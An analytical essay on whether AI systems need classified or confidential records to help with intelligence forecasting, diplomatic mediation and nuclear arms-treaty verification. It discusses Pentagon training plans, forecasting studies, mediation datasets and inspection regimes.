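Until 2026, language models at the Pentagon could read classified data, for example to help analyse targets in Iran, but weren't trained on it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. In March, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to train copies of commercial models in data centres accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. A defence official expected the training to make models more accurate at certain tasks, according to beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified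 data*.

The Pentagon planned to start by testing how well models perform with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. If it then ran the same tests on a model trained on classified data, it would learn how much that data adds.

In May, the Pentagon announced agreements to run more companies' models on its classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* lists eight, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, while Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026) counts seven. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for classified data, and Impact Level 7, for top secret and other highly sensitive data. It was unclear how many of the companies already had permission to operate there. Using documents released after a lawsuit, Biddle (2026) found in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts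 Reveal* that the tools on these networks grew out of July 2025 contracts, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes in areas such as military intelligence and decision-making.

Anthropic was not part of the May agreements, although its models had been the first on the classified networks. It had wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused. By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, according to an official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The switch was easier because Anthropic's models had been given classified files to read but had not been trained on them, so the Pentagon could give the same files to a new model. If it had trained Claude on its archive, it would have had to pay for that training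 again.

It isn't publicly known whether training on classified data has begun. Security rules also limit what models can do with less sensitive material. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official couldn't connect GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, to an email inbox or other software. This is one person's estimate, but it describes an access bottleneck that giving models classified documents wouldn't fix.

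### One model, many clearances

Agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments, and even staff with a security clearance see only the ones they need for their work. When a model reads documents to answer a question, software can check the user's permissions before fetching each one. Training the model on the documents removes that check, because its parameters mix what it learned from all of them, and any user's question might reveal a secret.

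Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised this problem when the Pentagon's plan became public. According to Engadget, he worried that staff across the department would share one model and learn things they weren't cleared to know. He was less worried about secrets reaching the public, since only the military would use these models.

The Pentagon could train a separate model for each set of permissions, but ten compartments could require up to 2^10, or 1,024, models. It would be cheaper to train one removable module per compartment, as Roland and colleagues did for subjects such as virology, because ten modules would cover every combination. But a small leak between modules matters much more if it reveals the name of a spy than a fact from a virology textbook.

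Keeping compartments of classified information apart also makes the advice worse. An intercepted order to move fuel may look routine to a model without access to satellite images of the tanks waiting for it. Human analysts have the same problem, but a model could combine far more sources than they can, so it loses more from the separation.

Both approaches depend on accurate labels. If officials classify too much, even a perfect permission check withholds documents the user should have. In October, the Pentagon announced a pilot programme that uses AI to manage classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The memo behind the programme attributed "dysfunction" to outdated procedures.

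### The claim that outsiders beat analysts by 30%

This effort is worthwhile only if classified information improves judgement, and a well-known claim suggests it may not. In November 2013, the columnist David Ignatius wrote in The Washington Post about a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. He reported that the top forecasters, drawn from universities and elsewhere, did about 30% better than the average for analysts "who could read intercepts and other secret data". Many people later described this as a victory for "superforecasters", the name the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, gave its most accurate volunteers.

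The origin of the 30% figure is unclear. People often link it to a study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues, which covered 139 questions. But fewer than 20% of those questions had closed when the column appeared, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. Ignatius may instead have heard about results from an earlier year.

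Goldstein's team compared the project with a prediction market on the intelligence community's classified network. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so a price of $0.60 on a $1 share implies a probability of about 60%. The analysts traded with points instead of money. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on the classified market, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

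The comparison used the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. In the score's simplest form, a 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09. The analysts' market scored 0.23, and the project's best method scored 0.15, about 35% lower.

But the project combined its forecasts differently. Its best method took volunteers' latest forecasts and gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and certain psychological traits. It then pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%. This last step makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If five people each say 70% for different reasons, together they have grounds for more than 70%.

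That adjustment can change the score considerably without any new information. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3. Squaring the odds gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. The error then falls from 0.09 to about 0.02 if the event happens, but rises from 0.49 to about 0.71 if it doesn't. The method therefore helps only if the original forecasts were too cautious.

A fairer comparison is between the analysts' prediction market and the one the project ran for its volunteers. The two did about equally well, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by technicalities, Yagudin and Arb (2022). The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market, so the reviewers think the way of combining forecasts explains part of the 35% gap. The researchers also picked the winning method after seeing the results, though several others came within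 2% of it. That method used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters, so it wasn't a test of superforecasters alone.

The most useful result for judging whether secrets help is that traders without classified information matched traders who had it. Secrets may have added little, or they may have helped while other weaknesses of the classified market cancelled out the gain. Only cleared staff could trade there, so there were fewer trades to correct a bad price. A commenter on the review also points out that traders might have been forecasting outside their expertise, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa guessing the price of the rouble.

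The choice of questions matters even more, because public volunteers had to be able to read each question and its answer had to become public soon afterwards. This rules out the questions where secrets should help most, such as whether a country is hiding a weapons programme. The study is fair evidence that secrets give little advantage in predicting public events over several months, but it has little bearing on hidden facts.

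### When both sides have the secrets

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the analysts' market with 99 forecasts from 41 highly regarded intelligence community reports. The reports rarely gave probabilities, so five experienced analysts read each report and estimated the probability it implied for each forecast. The average gap between these estimates and what happened was 0.416, compared with 0.302 for the market.

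People with access to classified information produced both sets of forecasts, so the study can't measure how much that information helps. It does suggest that people can have the information and still fail to state a useful conclusion. On 22 of the 83 questions rated by at least two readers, their estimates of the probability that the same report implied differed by 50 percentage points or more.

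Stastny and Lehner doubt that the market's lead came from its traders being able to use news that came out after the reports. The lead was largest when the market opened a question soon after the report, and it almost disappeared when the delay was more than 50 days. If later news were the cause, the lead should have grown with the delay.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, argued that the study had mostly measured the five readers' own views. The readers had given their own forecasts before estimating what each report implied, and the two sets were strongly correlated (0.52). Some correlation is natural because both concern the same events, but the readers may also have projected their own views onto vague wording. Mandel found that the readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, with Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188. This makes it hard to credit the market's result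 to the wisdom of crowds.

After reading the reports, the same five people forecast again, and their average score improved to 0.150. This comes close to testing one group with and without a secret document, though these analysts already had access to other secrets. Of the individual forecasts, 113 got better and 91 got worse. In 37 cases, a reader moved in the opposite direction to the report's own forecast, and 32 of those changes were improvements. The facts in a report may therefore be more useful than its conclusion, which is a reason to give a model the underlying evidence as well as the finished assessment.

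Better forecasts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Finished intelligence reports cited the classified prediction market only 10 to 20 times in total, by one official's estimate, and its funding ended in 2020. Of the 25 national security professionals Samotin and colleagues interviewed about the reasons, 60% pointed to bureaucratic politics and 56% to decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities. Intelligence agencies may adopt AI more readily. The CIA tested roughly 300 AI projects in one year, according to *CIA moves to embed AI across intelligence workflows*, though this doesn't show that officials would rely on AI in a crisis.

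### What AI can do with public information

If people can match analysts on many questions without classified information, a model might too. ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models' and people's forecasts on questions whose answers aren't yet known. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The institute expected models to match superforecasters around the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. But like the IARPA tournament, ForecastBench uses only questions whose answers become public.

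Models may also find things in public data that governments once needed spies to learn. In *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) expect models to combine satellite images, phone-location records, social media and written documents into one system that officials can question. They call this "CIA analysts in a data-center" and ran a preliminary uplift study. Such a system could uncover a secret that no single source contains. For example, a satellite image might show a new building, a nearby job advertisement might be for missile engineers, and phone records might show a known general there every Tuesday. Phone records are rarely free, but governments can often buy them.

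Models still have clear limits with satellite images. *EarthRecord*, a benchmark from November 2026, tests models on four decades of images of changing land. Six leading models got 92.0% of questions right when they could calculate the answer from measurements already in the record, but 61.1% when they first had to map something from the images themselves. Both sets of images were available to the models, so the difficulty was in interpreting them. Better models may remove this limit, though a hidden missile is harder to find than a shrunken forest.

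An opponent can also plant false information in public sources. *The impact of large language models on intelligence* (Dover) rates public models highly at combining open sources, but warns that even the most sophisticated systems are very vulnerable to manipulation. *Anchoring Intelligence* (Krohley, 2025) argues that military AI is only as good as its inputs. A secret source can be valuable even if it adds no new facts, because it can confirm that public information is true. Secret sources can be deceived too, but that usually takes more effort than making a fake video.

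Governments already use forecasts from the public in wartime. A Swedish defence research agency runs a forecasting poll called Glimt with the Ukrainian government and sends the forecasts of 20,000 volunteers around the world to Ukrainian intelligence, according to an opinion article in Jewish World Review.

### A worked crisis question

Suppose country A has massed troops on its border with country B. Country C, an ally of B, asks a model whether to send soldiers there within the month. The question has several parts, which need different information:

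| Part of the question | Useful evidence | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Could A attack this month? | Satellite images, rail traffic, soldiers' posts | Mostly public or for sale |
| How have similar build-ups ended? | Military history | Mostly public |
| Has A's leader decided to attack? | Intercepts, sources close to the leader | Secret, if it exists |
| Would C's soldiers deter A? | A's private red lines, past behaviour | Partly secret |
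| What risks will C accept? | C's own plans and commitments | Secret, but C has it |

Suppose 20% of similar build-ups ended in an attack, odds of 1 to 4. Satellite images then show field hospitals near the border, and these are three times as common before attacks as before exercises. This raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance of attack. So far the model has needed only public information.

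Now C's spies intercept an order to attack on Friday. If such an order is ten times as likely before a real attack as before a bluff, the odds of an attack become 30 to 4, and its chance rises to 88%. If A knows that C is listening and so often sends false orders, the order might be only twice as likely before a real attack as before a bluff, and the chance of attack is then 60%.

Whether the intercept matters depends on how high the risk must be before C acts. If C's leaders would send soldiers only when the risk exceeds 70%, public information alone would lead them to wait, and a reliable intercept would change their decision. If they would act at 40%, the public information was already enough. C's threshold is also secret, so a commercial model can't work out the right advice unless C tells it the threshold.

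In early 2022, anyone could buy satellite images of Russian forces gathering around Ukraine. American and British officials, who had secret reporting on Russia's plans, warned that an invasion was coming. French and German officials were more doubtful, even though Washington had shared some of its intelligence with them. The secret reporting helped governments judge Russia's intentions, but they still had to decide how much to trust it.

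### Which advice secrecy limits

Strategic advice needs little classified information when the question is what an opponent is able to do, how similar crises ended or how sanctions might affect an economy. Public information covers most of this, and better models should keep getting more out of it even if governments withhold their files.

Advice on a government's own options depends on secrets, but the government can supply them. Its red lines may fit on a page, so it can put them in a prompt on a secure network, without specially training the model. The agreements of 2026 remove much of this bottleneck for the United States military. A company or foreign government using an ordinary commercial model still can't get the same advice about American policy.

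The limit is hardest to overcome when the answer depends on one hidden fact, such as whether a leader has already given an order. A better model can use public clues to narrow the possibilities, but two may still fit the evidence equally well. More access to the government's own files won't show which is right if no spy has collected the missing fact. The limit tends to matter most when time is short, because an army's preparations eventually become visible to everyone.

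Training on secret archives could help a model learn from past crises how officials misread their opponents and which warnings proved reliable. It may not learn this well by reading a few files at a time. But there are few comparable crises, and a government's files often won't show what the opponent was thinking.

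## Can AI mediators learn diplomacy without the confidential record?

A government can give a model the records from its own side of a negotiation, but a mediator works with both sides. To learn mediation from past talks, a model would need files from at least two governments, which may still distrust each other.

Suppose two countries share a river. The upstream country publicly demands 70% of the water but would accept 45%. The downstream country demands 65% but would accept 50%. The demands add up to 135%, so the talks look hopeless, yet any upstream share between 45% and 50% would satisfy both. If they settle on 48%, the treaty records that number but not the private minimums, the offers each side withdrew or the instructions ministers sent to their delegations. That missing information, and the same information from talks that collapsed, would be the most useful material for training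 an AI mediator.

### Signed agreements and abandoned talks

PA-X, a database at the University of Edinburgh, collects the texts of peace agreements. PeaceRep's *PA-X Peace Agreement Database and Dataset now updated to Version 10* (2026) counts 2,257 agreements from over 170 peace processes between 1990 and 2025. Badanjak's *PA-X Peace Agreements Database* (2021) reports that only 116 of the 1,915 documents in an earlier version were comprehensive agreements, and only 74 were between countries that had fought each other.

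Badanjak, who managed the data, also says that PA-X leaves out failed talks, unpublished deals, and drafts. Drafts would show where each side started and what it might give up, but negotiators usually keep them confidential. During 2020 and 2021, her team found about 2.5 informal or one-sided ceasefires for every formal written one.

Most wartime talks fail to end the war. The political scientist Eric Min searched more than 350 sources for negotiations in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. In *Words of War*, he counts 189 periods of negotiation, 49 of which ended the war. His data show when the two sides talked and whether outsiders had pushed them into it, but not what either side offered. The last secret talks he found took place in 1965, and he warns that later ones may still be classified.

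A model that sees only the successes can't tell which proposals help. Imagine 100 negotiations that produce 25 signed agreements, 10 of which provide for international monitors. Two very different histories could lie behind them:

| | Success when a mediator proposed monitors | Success when nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| History A | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 80 (19%) |
| History B | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

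Proposing monitors correlates with success in history A and with failure in history B, but the 25 published texts could be identical in both. A model can't tell the two histories apart without some information about the 75 failures, however well it reasons.

Even a full list of offers wouldn't show whether they were sincere. Min argues that governments sometimes negotiate with no intention of settling, for example to satisfy outsiders. In his data, talks that the warring sides sought themselves ended the war 34% of the time, compared with 15% for talks that came from outside pressure. A government's private instructions to its negotiators would show more directly whether it intended to settle.

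### Substitutes for the record

Developers can get some of this material elsewhere. The *Foreign Relations of the United States* series publishes selected American documents, including notes of meetings and instructions to negotiators. The Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST) interviews American diplomats about their careers. WikiLeaks published a large set of American cables in 2010, and in 2011 Al Jazeera published the Palestine Papers, leaked Palestinian files on talks with Israel. Developers can also use transcripts of people bargaining in games and experiments. Meta trained Cicero (2022) on online games of Diplomacy, in which players make and break alliances through private messages. For the CraigslistBargain dataset (2018), paid participants played buyers and sellers haggling over second-hand goods.

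| Substitute | Approximate size | Delay | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Foreign Relations* series | Over 450 volumes since 1861 | Usually 30 years or more | The other side's private files |
| ADST interviews | Over 2,500 people | Often decades | Exact wording, and whatever people forget or hide |
| WikiLeaks cables | 251,287 cables | Up to several decades | Top secret material, other governments' files |
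| Palestine Papers | Nearly 1,700 files | 1 to 12 years | Israel's instructions and minimum terms |
| Diplomacy games | 12.9 million messages | None | Real interests, voters, lasting consequences |
| CraigslistBargain | 6,682 dialogues | None | Everything except price and persuasion |

Official releases are deliberately slow. According to the US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024), classified US records of permanent historical value become public automatically after 25 years unless a review finds grounds for an exemption. A record can be exempted if its release would seriously harm relations with a foreign government, which is a particular risk with records of negotiations. A classified cable from 2026 would normally stay closed until the end of 2051.

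AI has made the review faster. The department trained a model on reviewers' past decisions about cables from 1995 to 1997 and used it on later ones. By June 2024, the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the volume that people had to read by 80%. Cables still have to wait 25 years, but the queue after that is shorter. The *Foreign Relations* series takes even longer. The law sets a deadline of 30 years, which the editors often miss. For example, the volume on the 1978 Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel appeared in 2014.

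A model can still learn how people bargain from old records, because bluffing and saving face have not changed much since 1978. The records are less useful for learning how current leaders behave, or how drones and social media affect a ceasefire. The selection is also American, so a model trained on it would learn how talks looked from Washington and would be poorly prepared to mediate between two countries that distrust the United States.

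The Palestine Papers come closest to what a mediator would want, because they include minutes, maps and private positions from talks that ended without an agreement. They also show why such files are rare. The concessions in them embarrassed the Palestinian side. The files had leaked from the office of its chief negotiator, Saeb Erekat, who announced his resignation after they were published.

In games, researchers can see every message and every betrayal. In a role play, they can also write each side's secret instructions, so they know the least each side would accept. But those terms are invented, and the players have little at stake, since someone who loses a province in Diplomacy can start a new game the next day.

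Companies have done well with automated bargaining where the goals are simple and they own the results. *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (Ma, Mei and colleagues, 2024) notes that Walmart's automated negotiator reached agreements with 64% of the suppliers it approached, against a target of 20%. After each negotiation, Walmart knows whether the supplier signed and at what price, whereas an international mediator gets only a few results per decade.

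### Tools that use the substitutes

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has built some of the best-known tools of this kind, with funding from the Pentagon's AI office, according to WBGO (2025). For CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, researchers gave commercial language models the texts of 333 peace agreements and 79 news articles on possible talks between Russia and Ukraine. The models could search these documents while answering. (IADS's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* (2025), a summary of an article in The Economist, gives 374 agreements for the wider project, along with data from experts playing negotiation games.)

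The model identified the main issues that scholars already had, such as territory, security guarantees and monitoring, but the treaties it drafted were weaker. The most ambitious one had Ukraine sign a mutual defence pact with Russia, which had invaded it. After the researchers asked for a version closer to Ukraine's interests, the model produced one in which Ukraine stayed nonaligned but could later join NATO. CSIS concluded that such a tool also needs the latest intelligence and negotiating positions.

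According to CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds*, the lab's Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator lets a user assemble a deal from 20 possible terms and see how Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe would react. Each party has a score from 0 to 10 for how well a term meets its interests and another for how willing it is to compromise. If a party's satisfaction falls below a threshold, the simulator predicts that it will walk away.

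Those thresholds stand in for the private minimums in the river example. CSIS estimated the scores from a survey of policy specialists and people close to the negotiations, using a statistical method that allows for disagreement among them. The simulator makes it easy to explore what these experts believe and can reveal trade-offs that a negotiator had missed. But if the experts are wrong about what Moscow would accept, the simulator will be wrong too, and more computing power won't correct the error.

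CSIS later replaced the experts with GPT-4o-mini. In *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?*, the model played national leaders and answered the survey questions, mostly on the basis of news articles. Its answers and the experts' both ruled out Ukrainian NATO membership for the time being. But its answers showed Moscow as far less flexible about Ukraine rebuilding its arms industry than most experts expected.

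CSIS asked each question 1,000 times and averaged the answers, which removes most random variation but not any error the answers share. If single answers typically vary by 2 points, the average of 1,000 is uncertain by about 0.06 points, but it could still be 3 points from what the leader privately thinks. Only someone who knew Russia's real position could say whether the model or the experts were closer.

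Other tools give people easier access to history. ADST's *Negot[AI]tor* draws on the association's interviews and the *Foreign Relations* series to suggest negotiating strategies and anticipate responses. It is still in testing, and ADST emphasises its value for training. Akord.ai, from the nonprofit Conflict Dynamics International, uses 1,500 documents about Sudan, particularly past peace agreements. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) reports that it is meant for young people who want to take part in peacebuilding but don't know about earlier talks. The public record may give them much more information than they had.

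The State Department could go further, since it owns many of the missing files. Its internal chatbot, StateChat, had over 62,000 users by June 2026, and 98% of American diplomatic posts had adopted it, according to MeriTalk. StateChat is a general office assistant, and those figures don't measure how much it knows about past negotiations. But the department has also built secure connections to AI models and test environments for new tools, so its staff could try a negotiation assistant on internal records, though it would still advise only one side.

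### Recruiting people to disagree

Researchers can also create mediation data. Google DeepMind did this for the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in 2024 in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Small groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member wrote an opinion.

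One language model then drafted several statements that the group might support. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals.

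The models had learned from ratings by earlier participants, so the researchers had people's private opinions and the proposals those people rejected, both of which peace-agreement databases lack. For this kind of mediation, the researchers could overcome the data bottleneck by paying to recruit more participants.

However, volunteers with an opinion on the voting age have little reason to lie about it. They don't answer to an army or a parliament that could remove them for signing the wrong statement. They also only had to agree on wording, while the countries in the river example have to divide something both need, and each gains by hiding how little it would accept.

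Researchers could make the stakes more realistic by giving each participant a secret minimum and paying them according to the deal they reach. At $20 per negotiation, 10,000 negotiations would cost $200,000 and produce full records, including records of thousands of failures. A model could learn a lot about bluffing from these records, but it would be much harder to fund an experiment that teaches how a president behaves when a concession might start a coup.

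### Chatbots that don't ask

In June 2025, the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a nonprofit that advises on peace processes, tested how well ordinary chatbots advise people in conflicts. It gave six models three requests, one each from Syria, Sudan and Mexico, based on its own work there. IFIT's *AI on the Frontline* describes the models as leading free-access ones. Two teams of five researchers scored the answers on ten aspects of professional practice, including whether the model checked the situation before giving advice and warned of risks. The average score was 27 out of 100.

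The scores had improved a year later, as IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports:

| Model | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |
| Average | 26.7 | 37.1 |

None of the models reached IFIT's pass mark of 50. Gemini fell from first place to fifth over a year in which Google's models became more capable, so general capability doesn't seem to guarantee better advice. But the test used only three requests, so small changes in a model's style could move its score a lot.

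These failures are weak evidence that missing archives limit the models. Between the two tests, IFIT (2025) tried adding instructions to follow basic conflict-resolution practice, and the answers from ChatGPT and DeepSeek clearly improved. The models already had the knowledge but weren't using it. Much of their failure was in not finding out more about the conflict before giving advice, and no archive could have supplied what the person asking knew about it.

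### Trust and live confidences

Human mediators also work without the confidential record of most past negotiations. They have read some history and taken part in a few peace processes, and they rely on what the parties tell them in private. If a mediator in the river dispute knew each side's real minimum, finding a deal would take only simple arithmetic. This suggests that the main bottleneck for AI mediators is access, since they need the parties to confide in them.

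Practitioners' accounts mostly support this. In *AI and the Future of Mediation*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds report on a workshop that CSIS and the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference, held for more than 45 mediators and technology experts. Participants said the greatest pressures on mediators came from the number of actors in a conflict and from fragmented information. Their main concerns about adopting AI were trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. The report recommends tools that stay under the mediator's control, starting with a narrow pilot for simulating scenarios.

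Ma and colleagues found similar priorities among 32 experienced humanitarian negotiators, who bargain with armed groups and officials to get aid to civilians. The negotiators wanted help analysing situations and comparing compromises more than they wanted recommendations. They worried about putting confidential information into commercial models, but tolerated occasional factual errors because they already checked information with colleagues.

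None of these people had used a model trained on a large confidential archive, so they couldn't say how much one would help. Both studies also concern tools for human mediators, who bring their own experience, whereas an AI system that mediated by itself would have to get that experience from another source.

The archive would also help with another problem: even if both countries trust the mediator to keep secrets, each can gain by exaggerating the minimum share it would accept. Suppose the mediator always proposes the midpoint of the range that both say they would accept. If both are honest, that range gives the upstream country between 45% and 50%, so it gets 47.5%. If it falsely claims that its minimum is 49%, it gets 49.5%. But if the downstream country exaggerates too and claims to need 53%, the two minimums add up to 102% and the talks fail, although a deal was possible.

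In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied bargaining between a buyer and a seller who each have a private valuation, either of which might be the higher. They proved that no set of rules can make honesty in both sides' interest, leave both free to walk away, need no outside subsidy and still secure every worthwhile trade. A mediator therefore has to judge how much each side is exaggerating. Records of what governments claimed in past talks, alongside what they had privately authorised, would be the best training for that judgement.

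Protecting confidentiality makes mediation records scarcer. A presentation from UNCITRAL (2026), the UN commission on international trade law, describes a mediation tool called MAIA that uses only documents the parties upload and deletes the data after five minutes of inactivity. These protections give the parties a good reason to use the tool, but they leave no data for training future models. The parties could agree to seal a copy for 25 years instead, though some would then be less candid.

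### Secrets inside a sealed computer

*Confidential computing* might let two governments share private terms without trusting each other or the company that runs the model. A chip sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts its contents, so even the computer's operator can't read the data during processing. Before sending anything, each government gets a signed fingerprint of the program from the chip and checks that it matches the program both sides agreed on. Each then encrypts and sends the minimum terms it would accept. The program compares the two, releases only the result it was designed to release and erases the rest. Some data-centre chips can now run large language models this way.

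The result itself can reveal a country's secret minimum. If the program announces the midpoint of 47.5%, the upstream country, whose own minimum was 45%, can work out that the range ended at 50% and that the downstream country needs at least 50%. The program could instead announce only that a deal exists, but then a country could submit one false minimum after another. Each reply would halve the possibilities, so seven tries would locate the other side's minimum to within one percentage point. The program would have to accept only one submission from each side, or pick a random point within the range.

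The hardware isn't perfectly secure either. In 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from protected servers by intercepting signals between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which an intelligence service might well get. The two governments could guard the computer jointly or put it in a neutral country, but they would first have to agree on the guards or the country.

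The fingerprint identifies the model that is running but doesn't show whether it is fair. If an American company trained the model, a Russian delegation may suspect that it favours American positions, and nobody can rule that out by inspecting billions of parameters. *Re-Programming Peace* (Mathen and Sharma, 2025) warns that powerful actors may use AI tools to advance their own interests and so undermine trust in peace processes. For a simple comparison of numbers, both sides could replace the language model with a short program and check every line of it.

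A sealed computer is therefore most useful for narrow questions, such as whether two ranges overlap. Governments can rarely reduce a whole peace settlement to one number, and a leader may not have decided on a minimum before the talks begin. Some leaders would also refuse to enter their real terms into any machine, because they can deny a private remark to a mediator but not a document that carries their government's digital signature.

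## Does AI-assisted treaty verification have the sensor and inspection data it needs?

Governments that sign an arms treaty want to know whether the others are keeping it. AI could help with this checking, called *verification*, and it is one of the protective skills people would most like to have early. But verification depends on sensor readings and on inspections of sites that governments normally keep closed.

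### From a sensor reading to a finding

Suppose a treaty bans new missile silos. A satellite photographs a desert, software detects freshly dug earth, and an analyst compares the shape with known silos. The inspecting government checks whether the other side declared the site, may ask to visit it, and then decides whether the site violates the treaty.

| Step | What AI can add | Whose permission it takes |
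|---|---|---|
| Record a signal | Choosing where to point a sensor | The sensor's owner, and the host country for a ground station |
| Find unusual events | Sorting far more data than people can | Whoever holds the data |
| Identify an event | Matching it to known examples | Whoever holds the examples and the declarations |
| Confirm it on site | Planning the visit, analysing samples | The inspected country |
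| Decide whether it breaks the treaty | Setting out the evidence | Governments |

AI helps most in the second and third steps, but how much it can help depends on the data, which the main nuclear agreements handle very differently.

### Six nuclear tests among countless earthquakes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the most open data. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a network of more than 300 facilities that record vibrations in the ground, oceans and air or sample the air for radioactive material. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, software works out which signals came from the same event and sends member states automatic lists after one, four and six hours. Analysts then correct these and issue a reviewed bulletin within two days. The vibrations show where an event happened and whether it was probably natural, but they can't reliably show whether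 an explosion was nuclear. Proof has to come from radioactive particles or gas, which may take weeks to drift to a station.

Every country that has signed the treaty has a right to all the data and makes its own final judgement about a suspicious event. Scientists can also apply for access. CTBTO's *For Researchers and Experts* describes a free contract for stated purposes, such as improving machine learning for event detection. The contract has legal requirements, according to *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science*, so a company can't assume it may copy the archive into a training set for a commercial model.

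Developers can get seismic recordings, but very few contain a nuclear test. North Korea, the only country that has openly tested nuclear weapons this century, carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017, whereas the US Geological Survey locates about 20,000 earthquakes a year. Even a detector that catches only 61% of tests would catch all six about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on them doesn't show that a detector is reliable. All six tests were also at the same site, so they provide little evidence of how a test would look in different rock.

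Physics makes up for much of the missing data. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake happens when rock slides along a fault, which produces more sideways shaking. Seismologists can therefore tell most explosions from most earthquakes by comparing the strength of the compression waves with that of the sideways (shear) waves. They also have records from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 1,700 nuclear tests between them.

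Very small nuclear explosions are harder to detect, especially if a country muffles them by setting them off in a large underground cavity. The United States has accused China of resuming nuclear tests, and officials from the two countries met quietly in 2026 to discuss it, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A visit to the suspected site might settle the dispute. But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, which can't happen until several more countries ratify it, including the United States and China. Even then, 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection.

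### Why nuclear inspectors can't share their records

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has records from inside nuclear plants but shares much less than it holds. Its *safeguards* are checks that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors take measurements on site, verify the layout of facilities and install surveillance, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). They also rely on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret facilities. They follow up these tips much more often in countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency wider access.

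The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, forbids the agency to share what it learns with any state, organisation or person, with narrow exceptions. The agency can give specific information to its governing board and to staff who need it for their work, and it can publish summaries about nuclear material if the board and the countries concerned agree. Under the Additional Protocol, a country can shield sensitive equipment during a visit, as long as inspectors can still carry out the checks they came to make.

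An AI company therefore can't buy these records. The agency could train a model on its own computers, for example to find the few moments in months of surveillance video when someone moves a container. But as with compartments of classified information, the model might reveal one country's secrets to staff who work on another's plants. Countries let inspectors in partly because the agency keeps their secrets, so relaxing the rules to get more training data could also reduce inspectors' access.

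### What was lost with New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two sides exchanged data, notified each other of changes and inspected each other's bases (State Department, 2010). A *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that they had sent more than 2,300 notifications by some point in 2012, about a year after the treaty took effect. Each missile and bomber had its own identification code, so inspectors could compare what they found with what the other side had declared.

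Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year. Ten of these could be at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors chose one missile or bomber and checked how many warheads it carried. On a missile, the warheads stayed under a cover, and inspectors counted the bumps in it. If a country had overloaded seven of its 700 missiles and bombers, ten random checks would have had about a 10% chance of finding at least one, rising to about 65% if it had overloaded 70.

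Inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, Russia announced it was suspending its participation in the treaty. The State Department (2025) reported that Russia then stopped sending notifications, data updates and telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. The United States withheld its own in response.

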